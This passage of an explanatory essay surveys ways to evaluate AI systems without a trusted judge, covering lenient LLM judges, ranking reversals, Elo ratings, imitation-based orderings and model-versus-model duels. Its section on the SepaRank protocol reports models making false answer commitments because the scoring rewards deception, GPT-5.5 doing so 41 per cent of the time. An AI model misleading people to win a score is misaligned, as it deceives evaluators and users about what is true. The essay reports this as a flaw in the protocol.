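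Automated judges often make errors that lean in one direction. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a model that was given sample verdicts before judging answers. When most of the samples were acceptances, its acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than that of the human consensus. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. Adding more questions to the test would measure this leniency more precisely but would not remove it.

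A lenient judge can still rank two systems correctly. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If A is right 90 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, the judge scores them 93 and 86, so A still leads, but by 7 points instead of 10. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can also recover A's true score: (0.93 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.90. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a more careful method of this kind, which accounts for the judge's rates of correct and mistaken acceptance. The simple correction fails if the judge is lenient with one system and strict with the other.

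### How a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge marks two systems, A and B, on 100 yes-or-no questions, using its own answers as the key. The judge is right on 80 questions, and both systems get those 80 right. A gets 15 of the remaining 20 right, and B gets 5.

| System | Right answers | Answers that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 85 |
| B | 85 | 95 |

On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, a system matches the judge only by making the same mistake. A makes 5 of those mistakes and B makes 15, so B wins. A test of a thousand questions with the same proportions would also wrongly pick B, with more statistical confidence.

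Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*) prove that the ranking is always reversed on yes-or-no questions if every system being compared is right wherever the judge is right. Real systems don't meet that condition exactly, but they come close enough to affect rankings. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79 per cent of a large multiple-choice exam, to mark the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

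A judge that is usually right can still rank two systems wrongly. If it marks 90 per cent of each system's answers correctly, its errors could raise one system's score by up to 10 points and lower the other's by as much. Without knowing more about the errors, a tester can trust the ranking only if the scores differ by more than 20 points. The best models often differ by one or two points, and to separate those safely the judge would have to be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

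Of these results, this one most strongly supports the circularity objection. It applies to judges who mark by comparing answers with their own, as people do when they can't check an answer any other way.

### How few expert labels a weak judge can save

The usual remedy is to have experts mark some of the answers and use their labels to correct the judge's scores. Suppose a judging model accepts 80 per cent of a system's 10,000 answers. Experts then mark a random sample of 200 more answers and accept 75 per cent, while the judge accepts 82 per cent of the same sample. The judge's figure for the sample is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the system's score is 73 per cent.

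This correction removes the bias, however bad the judge is. It can also save money, because adding the judge's cheap verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed for a given precision. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it marks, the best unbiased method can at most halve that number, however many verdicts the judge gives. An estimate that would take 1,000 expert labels without the judge still takes at least 500 with it.

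The reason is easiest to see in an example. A system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The judge also marks 900 of the answers correctly: it rejects all 100 wrong answers, but it rejects 100 right ones as well. A rejection from this judge is therefore mistaken half the time, and only an expert can tell which half. The best possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, and the judge multiplies the value of each expert label by at most

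1 / (1 − ρ²).

Here ρ is 2/3, so the factor is 1.8, and about 556 expert labels are enough where 1,000 would otherwise be needed. If the judge's 100 errors came instead from accepting all the wrong answers, it would accept every answer. It would still be right 90 per cent of the time, but it would save no labels.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the factor usually stayed below two even when the judge was somewhat better than the system it marked, and it was often much lower. It exceeded two when leading models marked a far weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B marked Claude 3.5, the stronger model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit for the standard correction method rises to four.

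The theorem covers only tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, so it excludes those whose solutions a judge can check quickly. Dorner and colleagues say that larger savings are possible wherever judging is much easier than doing. The theorem also assumes that the tester picks the questions for the experts at random and wants to know one system's score.

Someone who only wants to rank two systems can do better without a judging model. If the engineer's systems give the same answer to 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, only the other ten can separate them. She can ask a metallurgist to answer those ten and see which system got more of the 100 right. She still needs someone who knows the answers, but for much less time.

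### When the experts are wrong

All of these corrections take the experts' labels as the truth, but experts make mistakes too. The people who ruled on the disputed claims for Marro and colleagues had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and skip claims outside their competence. The researchers had a second expert review every ruling that the first had made with low confidence, and brought in a third when the two disagreed. They did not have confident rulings reviewed, so any mistakes in those went uncorrected.

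Answer keys assembled by machine have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues used an AI search service to find out how the events in their news questions had turned out, and report that its error rate was below 5 per cent in their tests. In Dorner and colleagues' worst case, if 5 per cent of the marks are wrong, the errors could reverse the order of two systems whose true scores are less than 10 points apart. Dorner and colleagues make the same point about poorly instructed crowdworkers, whose majority vote can be less accurate than the system they are marking.

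The engineer could have a second metallurgist re-mark a random sample of questions without seeing the original labels. The key is most likely to be wrong where both systems disagree with it, but rechecking only those questions would miss every question where a system makes the same mistake as the key. Those shared mistakes give a weaker system credit for wrong answers.

A second opinion also helps only if the two experts make different mistakes. In Manheim's example of the cancer scans, a second doctor would have missed the same ten tumours and confirmed the first doctor's labels.

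## Systems that test each other

The rules of chess determine who won, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas two doctors can make the same mistake on a scan and confirm each other's labels. A short program that applies the rules but contains nothing about good play can record the results, and those are enough to rank players far stronger than any human. Each player also has to deal with the other's moves, so the test gets harder as they improve.

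### Ratings from wins and losses

Chess organisations turn results into a ranking with the Elo system, which gives every player a number. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, A's expected score in a game is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. Suppose A's rating is 1,700 and B's is 1,500. Then 10^(−200/400) is 0.316, and A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76, so A should take about 76 points from 100 games. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the scale has no top and needs no human on it. To find the ratings, a program looks for the numbers that make the recorded results most probable.

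A tester with only two systems can skip the ratings and have them play each other. If A's true expected score is 0.55 per game and there are no draws, A's expected lead after 400 games is about two standard errors.

In a larger pool, Elo ratings assume that one number per player can account for all the results. If A wins 70 per cent of its games against B, and B wins 70 per cent against C, the formula implies that A will win 84 per cent against C. But C might win 70 per cent against A, as in rock, paper, scissors, and then all three get the same rating. If an exact copy of C joins the pool and every pair plays equally often, B has two opponents it usually beats and A has two it usually loses to. B then gets the highest rating and A the lowest, although A still beats B 70 per cent of the time.

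A chess rating also covers only chess. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but couldn't play checkers. Adding more games helps, but the ranking then depends on which games the tester picks. In *PuzzlePlex* (2025), which rates language models on puzzles, o4-mini came 36 points above DeepSeek-R1 on the harder one-player puzzles and 29 points below it on the harder two-player ones. The margins of error were 100 points or more, so this reversal may be due to chance.

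If every chess program misjudges the same kind of endgame, the ranking still correctly shows which programs beat which. A new program that exploits the weakness will win games and rise in the ranking. The ranking works because being better at chess means winning at chess. The engineer has no equivalent test, because a system could win any contest about her alloy and still be wrong about it.

### Agents that imitate one another

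Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2012), in *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, looked for a contest that doesn't depend on one particular game. Earlier experiments had compared people with AI algorithms in small artificial environments, but the scores didn't show how far apart the two were. One explanation is that human intelligence developed among other intelligent agents, and a randomly generated environment almost never contains any. So a test might need other intelligent agents for the system to deal with, but not an intelligent judge.

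Their basic test is a version of Turing's imitation game, the one Mahoney wanted to replace with text prediction. It can run as follows.

1. A program picks a reference agent at random, with simple agents more likely than complex ones.
2. It sends the same random string of bits to the reference agent and to the system under test, and both send back an answer.
3. It checks whether the two answers are the same, then shows the system what the reference agent answered.
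4. After many rounds, the system's score depends on how often the answers matched.

If the reference agent always reverses the string, a good learner will infer the rule after a few rounds and match every later answer. The reference agent's output counts as the correct answer, so the judge only has to compare strings.

In the recursive version, agents that imitate well become more likely to serve as reference agents in the next round. Repeating this should produce more and more intelligent agents to imitate, without a person choosing them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that no program can carry out the full procedure, and that even a version with samples and time limits would take too long. They suggest pairing agents and computing Elo ratings instead, but see no reason to expect a consistent order, since a low-rated agent might imitate a high-rated one better than the high-rated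 one imitates it.

They also point out that some unintelligent machines are harder to imitate than many intelligent ones. One example is a program that reads its answers from a long table of random bits. Nobody without the table can predict its answers, but looking them up takes no intelligence.

In another variant, the reference agent tries to be hard to imitate. When each answer is one bit, this is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses a fair coin wins half the time against any opponent, so even the most intelligent system would win only half the time against it.

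A shared blind spot does little harm in the basic test. If no contestant can detect a pattern, they all do badly at imitating the agents that follow it, so the ranking depends on the other agents.

### Ordering systems by who can pass for whom

Mitropolsky's definition, which came out of a conversation with the computer scientist Santosh Vempala, replaces the simple judge with one of the two systems being compared. To find out whether A is at least as intelligent as B, a tester runs this experiment many times.

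1. A copy of B, called the distinguisher, learns that it will talk either to another copy of B or to a copy of A, with equal chances.
2. A program picks the partner at random. If the partner is an A, the program tells it to pretend to be a B. If it is a B, it simply receives the distinguisher's first message.
3. The distinguisher holds a conversation and guesses which kind of partner it had.

A is at least as intelligent as B, written A ≥_ε B, if B identifies its partner correctly with a probability of at most 1/2 + ε when A is the imitator, where ε is a small allowance. A is strictly more intelligent than B, written A >_ε B, if A ≥_ε B holds and B ≥_ε A does not. Suppose ε is 0.05, which sets the limit at 55 per cent. If B identifies its partner correctly 52 per cent of the time when A is the imitator, and A does so 90 per cent of the time when B is the imitator, then only A ≥_ε B holds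 and A ranks higher.

The ground truth here is a planted answer, because the program itself picks the partner. B can serve as the distinguisher even if it is much less intelligent than A, since it only has to recognize a B.

The order doesn't rank every pair of systems. If A writes only Finnish and B writes only Hungarian, each can immediately tell the other's writing from its own, so neither can pass for the other.

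The order may also fail to be transitive. A might pass for B, and B for C, even though A can't pass for C. Mitropolsky proves that the order is transitive for a restricted class of agents if the distinguisher may also consult a fresh copy of itself. When they act as distinguishers, these agents must sometimes ask their partner to imitate any other agent in the class, and their own imitations must not depend on what came earlier in the conversation.

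The proof has B ask its partner to imitate C. Since A passes for B, B can't tell A's imitation of C from its own. If C could tell the two imitations apart, B could too, by having a copy of itself play C and showing that copy the transcripts. C can't tell B's imitation from a real C, so it can't tell A's from a real C either. As Mitropolsky concedes, this assumes that agents actually do what they could do to win. The allowances can also add up, so with an ε of 0.05 at each step, C might identify A 60 per cent of the time, which is more than the definition permits.

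### Whether skill at imitation is intelligence

Mitropolsky argues that if system A can pass for system B, then A can do everything B can do, at least as far as B can tell. Mitropolsky compares this to pseudorandom numbers, which are as good as random ones for any program that can't tell the difference.

But B may be a poor judge. If B can prove theorems and A can only write text that looks like a proof, A will pass unless B asks for a proof and checks it. If B guesses at random, it is right half the time whoever its partner is, so by the definition every program is at least as intelligent as B, including the one that prints "paperclip" forever.

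A very intelligent system can also fail to pass for a simple one. If every copy of B holds the same secret 100-digit number, the copies can recognise one another by asking for it, and A can't work out the number however intelligent it is. Even without a secret, A may never have seen how B writes. Mitropolsky suggests letting A question a separate copy of B before the test to learn B's habits.

Recognising authors also seems to be a separate skill. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the right author of public texts, such as stories and reviews, only 5 per cent of the time, although its average stated confidence was 43 per cent. It named the wrong person with at least 80 per cent confidence in 5.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Two systems that know the same amount about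 metallurgy could therefore rank differently in Mitropolsky's order because one is better at recognising style.

If A and B both believe that aluminium turns brittle in the cold, the mistake lowers neither one's score. A third system that knows this is false has to repeat the mistake to pass for B. It can do that if it knows what B believes, whereas B may be unable to pass for the third system. A better-informed system can therefore still rank higher, but it gets credit only for knowing what others would say, not for being right.

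In March 2026, Mitropolsky had no results to report and acknowledged that current models might all do no better than chance against one another, in which case they would all tie.

### Duels over problems with checkable answers

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open problem how to design tests that don't stop at human level and need little or no human input. One attempt is to have models set problems for each other. Two mathematicians, Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior, held a similar contest in 1535. Each left thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's problems within fifty days would win. Tartaglia solved all thirty of Fior's, and Fior solved none of his. Tartaglia had found a method for solving cubic equations that nobody had published, but people who didn't understand the method could still see that he had won.

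In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), language models duel by setting each other programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short program that returns "true" when given a correct solution, such as two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. The model that proposes a puzzle must also submit a solution. If that solution fails, the opponent scores a point. If it works and the opponent can't find one, the proposer scores. If both succeed, neither scores. Running the code determines whether a solution is correct, so a mistake shared by all the models can't make a wrong solution count as correct.

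They ran 918 duels among 18 models for about $2,400 and computed Elo ratings. GPT-5.4 came first with 1,746, followed by GPT-5.5 (1,445) and Claude Opus 4.8 (1,337). GPT-4o came last with 135. The ratings correlated at 0.77 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, and at 0.84 with scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

The duels agree less well with other tests when comparing the strongest systems, where the engineer most needs help. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on four of the five benchmarks that Henniger and Poesia used for comparison, but GPT-5.4 was rated 301 points higher in the duels, which implies an expected score of 0.85 against GPT-5.5. That lead probably isn't luck, because GPT-5.4 stayed ahead in 97 per cent of the samples redrawn from the results. The two solved nearly the same share of valid puzzles, 98.9 and 97.6 per cent, but GPT-5.4 won 60 per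 cent of its turns as proposer, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-5.5.

So the ranking mostly reflects how well a model sets puzzles that it can solve and its opponent can't. A version of GPT-5.5 with less time to reason solved 89 per cent of the valid puzzles, the fifth-best result, but it was rated below Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 70 per cent. Presumably it lost many points by proposing puzzles it couldn't solve. Knowing one's own limits is a useful ability, but a tester may not want it to affect the ranking so much.

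*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary mathematics problems that have a single final answer. Each of 19 models wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. Whenever a solver's answer differed from the author's, a verifier program decided whether the problem was well-posed and which answer was right. The verifier threw out 11 of the 570 problems. Xu, Jin and colleagues estimated the solvers' abilities and the problems' difficulties together, as Marro and colleagues did for Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. A model's final rating is the average of its solver rating and its author rating, and the author rating depends on how hard the model's problems turned out to be.

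Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with a rating of 1,919 and GPT-5.4 second with 1,870, although GPT-5.4 was the better solver. They would swap places if solving counted for more than about 74 per cent of the rating instead of half. The problems got harder as stronger models joined. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6 per cent of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8 per cent of the other models' problems.

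The verifier was GPT-5.4, which was also competing. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat the verification on 414 problems, and the two models chose the same answer 99.4 per cent of the time. The researchers checked the two exceptions by hand and found that each model had been wrong once. This suggests that random errors are rare, but two verifiers that share a blind spot would also agree. If every model makes the same mistake on a problem, nobody notices, but the ranking isn't affected because they all get the point. If only one solver gets the problem right, the verifier has to choose between the answers, and a verifier that shares the majority's mistake will mark the correct answer wrong.

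A model can also measure how difficult problems are without setting them. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) grades the items of a C-test, a sequence test from the 1990s, by how much help a reference model needs to continue each one. Twelve other models did worse on items with higher grades, as they should if the grades measure difficulty. The weaker of two reference models, Qwen-3-8B, distinguished more finely among easy items but couldn't grade many of the hard ones. A test-maker may therefore need a strong model to grade a question's difficulty, even when a weak one could check the answer.

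### Questions that nobody marks

In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) want contests that also work for questions no program can check. In their post about the paper, *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, they accept the circularity objection as it applies to judges and conclude that the test should have no judge. They also object to duels, because a proposer can win by asking its opponent to guess a number it has chosen, or by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors.

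In the SepaRank protocol, the proposer writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Five other models, the solvers, each give a probability that the committed answer is yes. The solvers get Brier scores against that answer, and the proposer's score rises with the variance of their probabilities. If the solvers give 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.128. If the question is about a secret number, sensible solvers all give 0.5, so the variance is zero and the proposer scores nothing.

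Nobody validates the questions, and they don't have to be well-defined. The answer the proposer committed to counts as the ground truth, even if it is false. This is also true in a version where the question is a Python program that outputs 0 or 1, which lets the researchers see whether the proposer's answer was true.

Han and colleagues tested 11 models in ten games of 20 rounds for each version, with the models' reasoning turned down or off. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places with both programs and plain-language questions, and GPT-4o mini came last. With plain-language questions, the top two were too close to separate, according to arxiviq, a newsletter that summarises research papers. The scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but at only 0.61 with their results on one set of school mathematics problems. A high correlation is easier to get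 when the models differ as widely in ability as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.5, and the researchers acknowledge that their margins of error are wide.

The protocol rewards deception, so its ranking partly reflects how willing each model is to mislead, not just how intelligent it is. In the program version, 87 per cent of commitments were true, but the false ones earned proposers 2.4 times as much. GPT-5.5, the winner, was also the least honest; arxiviq reports that it made false commitments 41 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 97.5 per cent of the time and usually added comments to its programs, often explaining the computation. This made its questions easy, and it placed lower than the researchers had expected.

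Solvers also did well by predicting the proposer's answer instead of the correct one. One model kept asking whether the current year was 2025 and committing to "yes" as the answer. It did the same when it asked about 2026. Kimi K2.7 noticed the pattern and gave "yes" a probability of 1, regardless of the true year. Scoring systems against a panel's expectations has the same fault.

Suppose all the models wrongly answer that aluminium turns brittle in the cold. The question can't distinguish between them. Now suppose one model learns that aluminium doesn't turn brittle. When a mistaken model proposes the question and commits to "brittle", the solvers are scored against that answer. The correct model has a Brier loss of 0.81 if it honestly gives "brittle" a probability of 0.1, while the others lose only 0.01 by giving it 0.9. When the correct model is the proposer, it can commit to the right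 answer and all five solvers will get it wrong, but it earns nothing for the question because they agree with one another. It gains only indirectly, from their poor Brier scores. To earn a proposer's reward, it has to find a question on which the others disagree, and a fact that it alone has learned may not produce any disagreement among them.
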